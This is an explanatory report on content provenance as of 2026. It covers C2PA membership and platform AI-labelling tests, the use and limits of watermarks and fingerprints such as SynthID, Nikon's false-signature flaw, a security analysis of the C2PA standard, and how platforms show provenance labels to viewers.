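TikTok announced on 10 July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). C2PA (2026) confirmed the seat on 27 July, and its new chair, Clement Wolf, praised TikTok's "early and scaled implementation" of the standard. By then, TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, up from 1.3 billion videos in November 2025. Both totals include labels applied by several methods, including those creators add themselves, so they don't show how many came from a C2PA record.

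Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test two months later, on 21 September. They used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted these to four platforms from new, empty accounts, with only the eight videos going to YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's audit, March 2026 | Labelled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
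|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the researchers used more tools and far fewer files. But Instagram probably did improve. It seemed to ignore C2PA data in March, and in September it labelled every file from Google, OpenAI and Grok, the AI model available on X.

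Committee membership was a poor predictor of whether a platform labelled the files. TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both contained a C2PA record. X, which is no longer a member, labelled both. YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed its video in September. It did label a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, which may be how it detected the Luma video. Creators can remove a label that this system applied, but not one based on more reliable signals. A surviving record therefore still helps a platform that has its own detector, because it justifies a label that the creator can't remove.

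The researchers then downloaded their posts. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its AI label into the file, as both ordinary metadata and C2PA data. Some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. TikTok's labelling is an improvement on October 2025, when it left nothing in the file. Another platform can now read TikTok's AI label from the file, even if the generator's own record is missing.

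Services outside social media have done more to preserve the original record. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest content delivery networks, has a setting in its image service that keeps the manifest. If the service resizes a picture, it adds a signed entry for the change. In the company's example, a photo signed by a Nikon camera appears on a website with Nikon's manifest unchanged and Cloudflare's entry added. Newsrooms need this when a delivery network changes their pictures after publication.

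Cloudflare announced its setting for preserving Content Credentials in February 2025, and its documentation page *Preserve Content Credentials*, updated in August 2026, still describes it. Each customer has to turn the setting on. *Cloudflare Adopts Content Credentials for Image Authenticity* (Crouse, 2025) reported that about 20% of internet properties use Cloudflare, but that figure covers all of the company's customers, not only those who preserve records. In July 2026, IPTC found a manifest in 0.22% of the images it counted on news sites, which suggests that few news publishers have both signed pictures and a delivery service that keeps their records.

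Meta has turned to its users to label AI content. On 2 December 2026, it announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). The rule covers images, video and audio, whereas Instagram's earlier labelling requirement for creators left out images. When Meta detects an unlabelled post, it notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. If an account repeatedly breaks the rule, Meta will stop recommending it to new audiences.

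Creators now have a stronger reason to label their work. But the rule works only if Meta can detect unlabeled AI posts, and Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right". Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives. A photographer whose real picture Instagram mistakes for AI would need to prove that a camera took it. A signed record from the camera would be good evidence, but the photographer would need to have kept the original file, because the copy on Instagram has probably lost the record.

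## Watermarks and fingerprints as a backup for lost records

Platforms usually lose the manifest when they process an upload, but they keep the picture. A watermark or fingerprint can then lead back to a stored copy of the manifest, though it can rarely prove that the picture is unchanged since somebody signed it. The watermarks in wide use by late 2026 have a simpler purpose, showing that an AI tool made or edited a file.

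### From the picture to its stored record

A manifest is too large to hide in a picture, particularly if it includes a thumbnail, so the watermark carries only an identifier. Identifiers can be short: 38 bits are enough to give each of 200 billion pictures its own number. If the newspaper wanted this protection for the flood picture, its publishing system would work in this order:

1. It picks a new identifier and embeds it in the pixels as a watermark.
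2. It computes the hard binding from the watermarked picture. A hash computed earlier would no longer match, because the watermark changes the pixels.
3. It signs the manifest, puts one copy in the file and files another under the identifier in a manifest store.

When somebody checks a copy without a manifest, a decoder reads the identifier and the store returns the newspaper's manifest.

With a fingerprint, the newspaper stores the code in a database that points to the manifest. Nobody can strip a fingerprint, because the file never contained one, and the newspaper could also fingerprint pictures it published years ago. But two different pictures can have the same code, so a person has to review possible matches. For that review, the database needs thumbnails as well as codes, which costs more, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the Microsoft study. An operator that switches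 to a better fingerprinting method may also be unable to convert its old entries.

Someone has to keep the store and the decoder running for as long as the pictures circulate. Microsoft's researchers treat the design of these stores as an open question, including whether companies should pool them or link separate ones. They think a shared store could help a photographer whose real picture someone else has signed as AI-made, because it might still contain the photographer's own manifest with an earlier date. But if the store is offline or has no entry for the picture, even a readable watermark can't be used to recover the manifest. The researchers also warn that attackers could overload a validation service just before spreading a false story.

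### Microsoft's 60 combinations

The same researchers worked out what a checker can conclude when the three methods give different results. They assumed good conditions: a company generates the media in its own secure cloud, signs it there, uses all three methods and links the databases behind them. The file may have no manifest, a manifest whose hash matches, or one whose hash does not. The watermark may lead to a stored manifest that matches the file, to one that doesn't, or to nothing. It may also be undetectable, or the service that reads it may be down. Fingerprints have the same five outcomes. The researchers listed 60 combinations that attacks and errors could produce, and their table sorts them as follows:

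| Confidence | Combinations | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file's hash matches its own manifest or the one that the watermark leads to |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does not match |
| Lowest | 18 | The watermark leads to no manifest, and only the fingerprint finds a match |
| None | 12 | Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint leads to anything |

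The 20 high-confidence combinations fall into two groups. In the first group of 16, the file still contains a valid manifest and the hash matches. Confidence is then high regardless of the watermark and fingerprint, even if software can detect neither.

In the other four, the file's manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. This can happen when someone removes the manifest without changing anything the hash covers. It can also happen when someone replaces the manifest with a false one, and the watermark then recovers the original.

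These numbers count types of outcome, not how often each occurs. The researchers expect most files to lead to no record until C2PA is more common.

The researchers use "high confidence" to mean knowing that the file is the one the company signed and that nobody has changed its provenance statements. A watermark alone can't establish the first point, because it is designed to survive changes. If someone swaps a face in a watermarked picture, a detector may find the same watermark before and after. Detection is also probabilistic, with some false alarms and misses. A fingerprint has a similar weakness, since it too is meant to stay the same after small edits. In both high-confidence situations, the hard binding provides the proof, and the watermark only helps to find it.

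The researchers seem too strict about fingerprints, though. In eight of the 60 combinations, a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, yet they rate these as low or lowest confidence, pending human review. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file is an exact copy, however the checker found the manifest. By that reasoning, 28 combinations would qualify instead of 20.

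### A re-encoded copy of the flood picture

Suppose a platform recompresses the flood picture and drops its manifest, but the watermark survives. A validator reads its identifier and retrieves the newspaper's manifest from the store. The hash in that manifest doesn't match the copy, but the fingerprint database returns the same picture. In Microsoft's table, the result is "media modified", with low confidence.

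The validator can verify that the stored manifest is genuine and unaltered. The copy probably derives from the picture that the manifest describes, unless somebody has forged the watermark. But the copy may no longer show what the original showed, and the validator can't rule this out. A small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint, and the thumbnail in the stored manifest may be too small to reveal, for example, an altered street sign.

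The researchers recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results, because people may trust a weak result too much. They would reserve weaker ones for forensic investigators. A reader who checked the flood picture would then see no result, even though the validator had found the newspaper's record.

Almost every copy on a platform that recompresses images has this problem. Even a platform that left the pixels unchanged could break the match by deleting the camera settings, since the hash usually covers those too. A platform could sign a new manifest for its own copy, but then it would hardly need the watermark. For the flood picture, the researchers' second-best option of showing the newspaper's record, clearly marked as a weaker result, looks more useful.

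### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A file can also have a valid manifest and a watermark that contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested this with 500 images from Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator. They made seven versions of each image, 3,500 in all:

- One version had neither a watermark nor a manifest.
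- One had only a watermark that marked it as AI-generated.
- One had the watermark and a manifest that disclosed the use of AI.
- Four had the watermark and a manifest that recorded only a human edit. Three of these had first gone through ordinary changes such as compression and cropping.

All 2,000 images with the misleading manifest passed both the signature check and the watermark check. The researchers didn't have to break any cryptography, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that an image came from AI. They also submitted one image to the public Content Credentials Verify website with each manifest. The site described the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one.

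The site did warn that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had signed with their own certificate. In C2PA's terms, the manifests were valid but not trusted. The test therefore doesn't show how easily someone could get a trusted signature on a misleading manifest, which the next section discusses.

As a remedy, Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint check that flags any file with an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. The check sorted all 3,500 images correctly, but errors were very unlikely in this test. The watermark has 256 bits, and the detector reports it if at least 192 are right. An unmarked image gets about 128 right by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above the average. The marked images all got at least 90% of the bits right, even after the changes. The researchers used a single, strong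 watermark, controlled both the marking and the detection, and included no real photographs.

The same results show why finding a manifest is harder than detecting AI output. The worst image had about 25 wrong bits. A detector can tolerate those errors because it checks for a known pattern, but a decoder must recover an unknown identifier exactly. Some of the 256 bits must therefore be used for error correction.

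Even a reliable joint check can't show which record is wrong. A forger may have left out the AI origin, or an editing program may have signed an honest edit without a record of where the picture came from. Someone may also have added a forged AI watermark to a real photo, which the check would then flag as fake. Both records can even be accurate, for example if a camera signed a photo and its owner later removed a stranger from it with an AI editing program that ignored C2PA.

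Nemecek and colleagues knew of no verification tool in use that compared the two signals, but some tools now read both. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app checks for the SynthID watermark and for Content Credentials. OpenAI's checking service for developers reports the two results separately. The sample response in OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows an image with a trusted OpenAI manifest but no detectable watermark. A newsroom that uses the service has to decide for itself what such a mismatch means.

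### Removal, forgery and access to decoders

Watermarks survive much of the ordinary processing that destroys a manifest, but they don't stop a skilled attacker. *Media Integrity and Authentication* cites research in which attackers removed watermarks from images and audio almost completely, with little loss of quality. It also predicts that states and other advanced attackers will be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that attackers can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks.

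Forgery is difficult but possible. If someone copies a watermark onto another picture, the decoder returns a valid identifier for the wrong picture. A fingerprint can help catch this, because the forged picture will normally look different from the one in the database. Fingerprints may be more useful for checking watermarks than for finding manifests.

Widely used watermarks don't separate checking from marking as cleanly as a signature's public and private keys do. Someone who knows how a watermark works can detect it, but may also be able to remove or forge it. Even without that knowledge, an attacker with unlimited access to a decoder can learn from its results. Microsoft's researchers therefore want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before companies open their detectors to the public.

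Detection errors increase as a file collects watermarks, so the camera, the editing program and the newspaper can't all keep adding their own. A secret decoder is safer than a public one, but fact-checkers without access to it can't check for a watermark, and those with access have to trust the operator's result.

As a compromise, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, with restrictions, after testing it with journalists and researchers. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users must sign in, daily limits apply, and the terms ban bulk checking by software. The site deletes each upload after the check but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

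For an image, the detector reports only whether it found a watermark. The 2025 test version also showed where in the image the watermark was, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. Google may have dropped this detail for security, since attackers learn less from a plain yes or no.

### Watermarks in use

SynthID has spread quickly. Google had marked over 10 billion items by May 2025 and over 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) gives an October total of over 180 billion, along with 240,000 years of audio. Google was therefore marking roughly half a billion images and videos a day between May and October. People make about a million checks a day through Google Search, the Gemini app and Chrome, or about one for every 500 new images and videos.

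Google's detector also covers OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google has announced that Apple will follow. InfoQ (2026) listed the voice company ElevenLabs as another adopter in May, but Google did not name it among the detector's partners in October. OpenAI adds SynthID to images and audio, and puts Content Credentials in its images as well. It has discontinued its video generator, Sora. (In the EU, OpenAI also watermarks ChatGPT's text, which a later section covers.)

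Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, use their own watermarks. EBU (2026), the union of Europe's public broadcasters, reviewed the public detectors that both companies launched in the summer of 2026:

| Company | Watermark | Where the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Nvidia, Kakao | SynthID | Google's detector |
| OpenAI | SynthID | Google's detector or OpenAI's own page |
| Meta | Content Seal | Meta's detector |
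| ByteDance | Its own | TikTok's detector, still a preview |

A fact-checker with an unknown picture therefore has to try at least three websites. In a Reuters test, Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Outsiders can now use TikTok's detector to check whether a clip has TikTok's watermark, which partly solves the problem described earlier, but they still can't read the watermark themselves.

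Independent figures on accuracy are scarce. In DeepMind's own tests, Rijo reports, a version of SynthID for partners detected 99.72% of marked images after severe changes, compared with 83.37% for the next best method, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. If the public detector were as accurate as the partner version, finding a watermark would multiply the odds that one of the covered AI tools had processed an image by about 1,000. But if half of all AI images came from these tools, finding no watermark would only halve the odds that an image was AI-made.

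Even a correct watermark detection recovers little of the information in a lost manifest. Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI", which could describe a fully generated image of a flood or a real flood photo with a stranger removed. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the two methods as complementary, with the manifest providing detail and the watermark serving as a backup when the manifest is gone. For an AI image, the watermark still shows that AI was used, which is what most viewers want to know. A press photographer's picture has no such backup, because these companies mainly watermark AI output.

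## False records and validators that disagree

A file can pass every C2PA check and still have a false record, and two validators can reach opposite results on the same file. Both have happened with pictures from the Nikon Z6III camera. In 2026 a group of security researchers examined the C2PA standard and concluded that nobody should rely on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

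### Nikon's false signatures

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let the Z6III sign photos. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack reported that he had got a Z6III with signing turned on to sign a picture from his other Z6III, which had signing turned off. The result passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's public verification site, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*. The camera had signed the other camera's picture in the normal way, without Horshack breaking any cryptography.

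Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. It had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later that month Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon then emailed everyone registered for the service to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing photos no longer counted as proof of provenance.

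After the suspension, a Z6III could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the camera lost its certificate only when it connected.

Sources disagree about when Nikon revoked the certificates. Nikon sent its email in September 2025, and PetaPixel reported the same month that Horshack's pictures failed validation if the software was set to check for revocation. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the revocation to November in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the security analysis mentioned above. But in a summary dated 23 April 2026, they write that a validator still accepted the signature "over six months later", which fits a revocation in September but not one in November. Nikon therefore probably revoked Horshack's certificate in September. The November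 date could be a mistake or refer to a later step, such as revoking the remaining certificates.

Nikon had still not restored the service on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Horshack and the German technology site heise online, in *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, had both expected new firmware to fix the problem. Version 2.01 came out in October 2026, but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes to lenses, menus and exposure, and none to signing. The service, which ran for nine days after its launch more than a year earlier, was probably still off.

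### An independent analysis of the standard

Most of the researchers behind the 2026 analysis work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Their co-authors are Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz, who runs his own photo-analysis service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, several public validators and version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products, and took test photos with a Google Pixel 10. The paper appeared in April and was revised in June. Its summary extends the conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the specification.

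The study includes the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers describe mathematically what each party sends and checks and which keys an attacker lacks, and they assume that nobody can break the cryptography. A program then works out every kind of exchange that could have led to what one party sees. Suppose a validator has accepted a manifest. If every possible exchange includes a camera that signed exactly those assertions, the camera and the validator agree on the assertions. If some possible exchange has a time-stamp other than the one the camera received, they do not agree on the time.

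Ordinary tests show only that particular attacks fail, whereas a formal analysis can rule out every attack its model covers. But these models usually assume that an honest device signs only what it should, so they would not have revealed Nikon's flaw.

Golaszewski and colleagues measured C2PA against five goals. C2PA itself claims the first two, and the researchers consider the other three essential for any provenance system:

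1. **Claim integrity.** A validator can detect changes to the signed record.
2. **Weak file integrity.** A validator can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
3. **Time-stamp agreement.** The signer and the validator agree on the time-stamp.
4. **Validator consistency.** Validators with the same specification version and the same trust lists reach the same result.
5. **Strong file integrity.** A validator can detect a change anywhere in the file.

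The researchers conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, but this conclusion depends on a compromised key. An attacker with such a key can sign anything, and if validators ignore the revocation, all five goals fail. Against an attacker without a key, the first two goals seem to hold. The formal models show that signers and validators do agree on the assertions. UMBC's *Talk* (2026), an earlier abstract of the work, says C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to assertions evident.

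Six findings support the overall conclusion. Some of the flaws are in the standard, some in products and some in how C2PA governs them:

| Finding | What it undermines | Where the flaw mainly lies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can replace a time-stamp | Time-stamp agreement | The standard |
| Validators need not check for revocation | All five goals, once a key is compromised | The standard, and validators' default settings |
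| Validators contradict each other | Validator consistency | The standard and products |
| Some data can change without detection | Strong file integrity | The standard, and makers' choices about what to sign |
| Records expire | C2PA's statement that manifests can stay valid indefinitely | Products that sign without a time-stamp |
| Certification involves no technical review | C2PA's assurance that listed products follow the standard | Governance |

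Neither C2PA nor Adobe seems to have replied publicly to the study, so the best guide to C2PA's position is its documents and the changes it has made since version 2.2.

### Replaceable time-stamps

The outside authority adds its time-stamp only after the camera has signed. If s is the camera's signature, H the hash function and t the time-stamp:

s = Sign_camera(claim)

t = Sign_authority(H(s), time)

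The signature does not cover the time-stamp, so someone can replace the time-stamp with another that covers the same signature, and both the signature and the new time-stamp will still pass their checks. The researchers altered the time-stamp on an image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. They also found that conforming validators may accept conflicting time-stamps.

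The damage is limited because an honest authority certifies only the current time. A replacement would normally make a record look newer than it is, so it would not easily make a new fake look old. It could still cast doubt on a genuine photo, for example by making it seem that the photographer signed it long after the event.

Golaszewski and colleagues propose fixing this by putting time-stamped evidence into the assertions. The signature would then cover the evidence, so replacing it would invalidate the signature. Since version 2.2, C2PA has let signers state a signing time, but that time is only as reliable as the signer's clock. C2PA's list of changes in version 2.3 includes nothing that ties the outside time-stamp to the signed data, and the researchers say version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns.

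### Revoked certificates that still pass

C2PA does not require validators to check for revocation, so one that reports a signature as valid may simply not have looked.

Nikon revoked its certificates, but PetaPixel reported that the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default, although C2PA's software for developers could. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used open-source tool, to change the default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he was right on this point, because a camera maker cannot make other companies' software check for revocation.

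C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional because an online query can reveal which file someone is examining. The only method it permits is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which software asks about a single certificate. It forbids revocation lists, which are files of all the certificates that an authority has withdrawn. A validator downloads the whole list and searches it locally, so the authority does not learn which certificate is being checked. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the ban a mistake because lists protect privacy better than OCSP, and they want C2PA to require strict checks by privacy-preserving methods. The lists could become very long, though, if devices use a separate certificate for every photo, as the Pixel 10 does.

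Some validators avoid online queries by reading an OCSP answer that the signer stored in the file. Google's published validation code includes a component for this. A validator from the software company Encypher relies only on these stored answers, so it works offline and always gives the same result for the same inputs. But an answer from the day of signing shows only that the certificate was good that day. If a maker discovers a flaw a week later, the old answer in the file still lists the certificate as good. Since version 2.2, a later signer has been able to add fresh revocation information in an update manifest, but someone spreading a false record has no reason to add it.

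Verification is not private even when tools skip the revocation check. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares the study with research on surveillance risks by Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS. Websites that check uploaded files receive the whole file, its provenance data and the user's IP address. Even a tool that checks files on the user's own computer contacted a server every minute during a session, which reveals when and for how long an investigator is working. Users of these tools therefore lose some privacy and may still not learn that a certificate has been revoked.

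Even a strict validator could accept false records if it relied on the wrong date. C2PA wants old records to outlast their certificates, so a record's validity depends on whether its certificate was good at the time of signing. C2PA's security notes say people can validate manifests indefinitely, even if the credentials are "later expired or revoked". This makes sense if a thief steals a key in June, because photos from May are still genuine. But Nikon's certificates were unreliable from the first day, and the false signatures came before the revocation, so a validator that counted only from the revocation date would still accept them. Nikon told its users that all the earlier credentials were invalid, but validators need the date from which the certificates were unreliable in a form that software can read.

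### Validators that contradict each other

Golaszewski and colleagues checked one of Horshack's signed images with two products that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, and a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit may have rejected the image for some other reason. The researchers also found that users can get contradictory answers about whether an image is AI-generated. (This is separate from the conflicts between a manifest and a watermark described earlier, since here the tools read the same manifest.)

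Validators disagree partly because the specification keeps changing and they do not all follow the same version. C2PA requires a validator to support at least one version, and the validator may ignore any element from a version it does not support and process the rest. If a photo editor records an AI edit in a new type of entry, an up-to-date validator would show the edit, but an older one could leave it out and still report a valid signature.

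C2PA allows this so that old software can open new files. It recommends, but does not require, that designers tell users when their software can interpret only part of a manifest. UMBC's abstract lists the freedom to ignore malformed fields among the standard's "inappropriately liberal policies".

Validators can also disagree because they use different trust lists. C2PA began with an interim list of accepted certificates, which it froze on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official list with stricter rules. It still treats content signed under the old list as valid under what it calls the legacy trust model, and it encourages software makers to show users the difference. A validator that uses only the official list may describe a photo from 2025 as untrusted, while one that also uses the old list accepts it.

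Such a disagreement would not count against C2PA under the researchers' definition, which compares only validators with the same version and trust lists. It's unclear how many of the contradictions between public tools would remain if they shared both. But the reason for a contradiction matters little to someone checking a photo. A newsroom that publishes a validator's result should at least name the validator.

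The researchers want C2PA to mandate consistent results, and version 2.3 helps a little by adding two optional statements. A signing program can now state which version of the specification it followed, which addresses one of their complaints. Software that checks an earlier manifest in a file's history can record which trust list it used.

### A location that the signature does not cover

C2PA leaves the manifest itself out of the hash and lets a signer leave out other data too, so that the owner can later delete something sensitive without invalidating the record. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS position.

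Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photo from this phone. Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change. Because the hash leaves out the bytes that store the location, a validator can't distinguish a deleted location from a false one.

C2PA's guarantee still holds in this test because it covers only the bytes inside the hash. The test shows a failure of strong file integrity, which C2PA never claimed to provide. But a viewer who sees a location beside a valid signature will reasonably assume that the signature covers it, and the location may be the most important fact about a photo of a flood or an airstrike.

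The researchers suggest handling deletions with extra signatures. For example, a phone could sign the location separately, so its owner could remove it but nobody could replace it unnoticed. Google could also put the location in an assertion, which C2PA already lets a later signer remove, but the owner would then need a program that can sign the change. Validator makers could help sooner by clearly marking unsigned data or hiding it.

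According to the study, Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, but the study's summary does not list them. The most likely change involves ordinary photo metadata, such as the camera settings. In their abstract, the UMBC researchers criticised the first Pixel 10 software for leaving important metadata out of the signed claims and implied that Google had since improved it. The location was evidently still outside the hash when the researchers made their example. Version 2.3 of the standard did not reduce such exclusions and extended them to a second method of hashing files.

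### Records that expire

Arizona's Secretary of State ran a pilot with signed images. One of them passed validation in January 2025, but a year later the same file failed on both the Verify site and Adobe's Inspect.

The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Expiry should matter only if the manifest has no trusted time-stamp, so the Arizona image may have lacked one. The change of trust lists in January 2026 may also have contributed, although C2PA had promised to keep accepting content signed under the interim list as valid.

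US rules require people to keep some records for much longer than a year. Golaszewski and colleagues cite 22 months for election records, two years for political advertisements and 25 months for certain financial records. An election office could keep a signed image for the required time, then find that nobody can verify it when a dispute arises.

The researchers' main recommendations do not include a separate remedy for expiry. The obvious remedy would be to make the optional time-stamps compulsory, and the researchers' proposal to bind time-stamps more securely would make them more reliable. Validators would still have to recognise the authorities behind old records.

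McCollum points out that expiry may also reduce a privacy risk. Castellanos warns that a long provenance history could help someone build a profile of a journalist or activist over many years. If records stop validating within a year, a reliable automated profile cannot go back as far. This protection is weak, though, because an expired manifest can still be read, and someone compiling a profile may not care whether the signature validates.

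### What C2PA certifies

C2PA's conformance programme is meant to keep unreliable products out of the system. It covers products that create manifests, validators that check them and authorities that issue certificates. C2PA puts approved products on a public list, which it says conveys confidence in their security and "guarantees interoperability".

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes how a product gets onto C2PA's list. The company signs a legal agreement and sends in evidence such as diagrams and documentation. If the product creates manifests, the company must explain how it generates and stores signing keys and prevents abuse. Programme staff resolve any questions with the applicant, and C2PA lists the product if they approve it.

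A product that creates manifests also gets one of two assurance levels, which indicate how confident others can be that its signatures reflect its intended behaviour. Level 2 has stricter security requirements. C2PA sets the maximum level for each product, and the certificate in each device states that device's level, which may be lower. A validator could use the stated level to distinguish a phone that keeps its key in a secure chip from a program with weaker protection.

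Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the programme relies mostly on what companies report about themselves. C2PA does not examine source code or test how products work, and it sets no security requirements for validators. Consistent with this, the Content Authenticity Initiative mentions security requirements for products that create manifests, but says only that validators must produce correct results under the specification. Because the specification makes the revocation check optional, a validator that accepts Nikon's revoked certificates can still conform.

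The researchers recommend independent security audits of certified products, and the Nikon case supports that recommendation. Whether or not the Z6III went through the programme, a document review would have caught the flaw only if Nikon had thought to describe it. A reviewer would have had reason to ask, though, because C2PA warns in its security notes that attackers might feed a camera data that did not come through its lens. Horshack found the flaw in about a week, with a camera and no access to Nikon's code, which suggests that even a short practical test can find serious problems. The study examined an early version of the programme, however, and C2PA may tighten it.

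### Signing offline

An AI company that signs images on its own servers can replace a key or stop signing immediately. A camera is in the hands of its owner, who may be the person trying to create a false record. It may also be offline for weeks, unable to get an outside time-stamp, install a security update or receive an instruction to stop signing. This is why some Nikon cameras could keep using their certificates after the suspension.

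Secure hardware solves part of this problem. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain how Google's Pixel 10 obtains its certificates:

1. A separate security chip in the phone generates a signing key and stores it so that even the owner should not be able to extract it.
2. The phone sends Google's certificate authority evidence, backed by the hardware, that it is a genuine phone, that it started up securely and that the request comes from the real camera app. The evidence includes how recently the phone received security updates.
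3. If the evidence is satisfactory, the authority certifies the key.
4. The phone uses that key for one photo only, so nobody can link two photos by comparing their keys.

A copy of the camera app on a modified phone should therefore fail to get a certificate, and a thief should be unable to copy a stolen phone's keys. The Pixel's camera app reached Level 2, the highest level that C2PA has defined. The hardware protects the key and identifies the app, but it can't check whether the app signs the right things. The photo whose location the researchers changed came from a phone with this rating. Lynch and Hanna also acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the app and the operating system being intact and up to date.

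Google's Pixel 10 keeps a second clock in a secure part of the phone, separate from the one the owner can set. The phone synchronises this clock when it is online and can use it to sign time-stamps offline, as long as nobody turns the phone off. A photo taken in a remote area should therefore remain verifiable after its certificate expires. But because the same phone signs both the picture and the time, an attacker who defeats its secure hardware makes both unreliable, whereas a time-stamp from an outside authority would still be independent.

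Using a new certificate for each photo only partly protects photographers. McCollum notes that the study found enough consistent metadata in manifests, such as the versions of editing tools, to link pictures from one device. Using so many certificates may also make revocation harder. Google designed its system so that even it cannot tell which certificates went to the same phone. If it discovered that one Pixel had been signing false pictures, it could refuse new certificates to phones with the same outdated software, but it apparently could not identify the certificates that this phone had already used. Google would then have to leave them valid or, as Nikon did, revoke those of many honest photographers as well.

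## What viewers see and what they conclude

Even when a provenance record survives the upload and passes every check, most viewers see only an icon or a few words. In experiments, such labels change what people believe, but usually only slightly and sometimes in the wrong direction. Many people take a label about a picture's origin as a judgment of whether the story is true.

### What the platforms display

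C2PA's design guidance describes four levels of display, from a small indicator that a record exists to a separate forensic tool that shows every signature. In the current version, the stated aim is to help viewers understand an item's history and decide how much to trust it. In an earlier version, C2PA called it critical that viewers develop "trust in the system itself, over the individual data presented". That priority seems backwards, because a genuine signature can cover a false statement, as happened with Nikon's camera.

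In February 2026, Microsoft's researchers made an image with Microsoft Designer, which attached Content Credentials, and shared it on several platforms. *Media Integrity and Authentication* shows what appeared:

| Platform | What viewers saw | Why it appeared | How to see more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | The Content Credentials icon | LinkedIn read the record | Click the icon to see the provenance |
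| Facebook and Instagram | "AI info" | The person posting declared it | Click the label |
| TikTok | An AI label | The person posting declared it | Click the label |
| YouTube | A tag about altered or synthetic content | The person posting declared it | Open the details |

Only LinkedIn's icon came from the signed record. The other labels relied on the word of the person posting, although the file contained a record. (Instagram has probably changed since then, judging by its results in the September upload test.)

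Label placement also varies by platform. Kuipers (2025) collected over 12,000 videos for *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* and found that TikTok put its label in the video player. YouTube Shorts mostly put its label in the expanded description, where few people are likely to look, though a small number of sensitive videos had a more prominent one. YouTube also didn't show viewers whether the creator had disclosed the use of AI or the platform had added the label itself.

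### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In 2024 Meta labeled some only lightly edited photographs "Made with AI". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that users who thought Meta had wrongly flagged their pictures protested, and that Meta hurriedly changed the label to "AI info".

Meta's "Made with AI" label correctly described a forged picture of a flood generated entirely with AI, but it misled viewers about a photograph in which an AI tool had only removed a speck of dust. Its replacement, "AI info", is not false for either picture, but it tells viewers almost nothing. The change made the label fairer to photographers but weakened it as a warning about forgeries.

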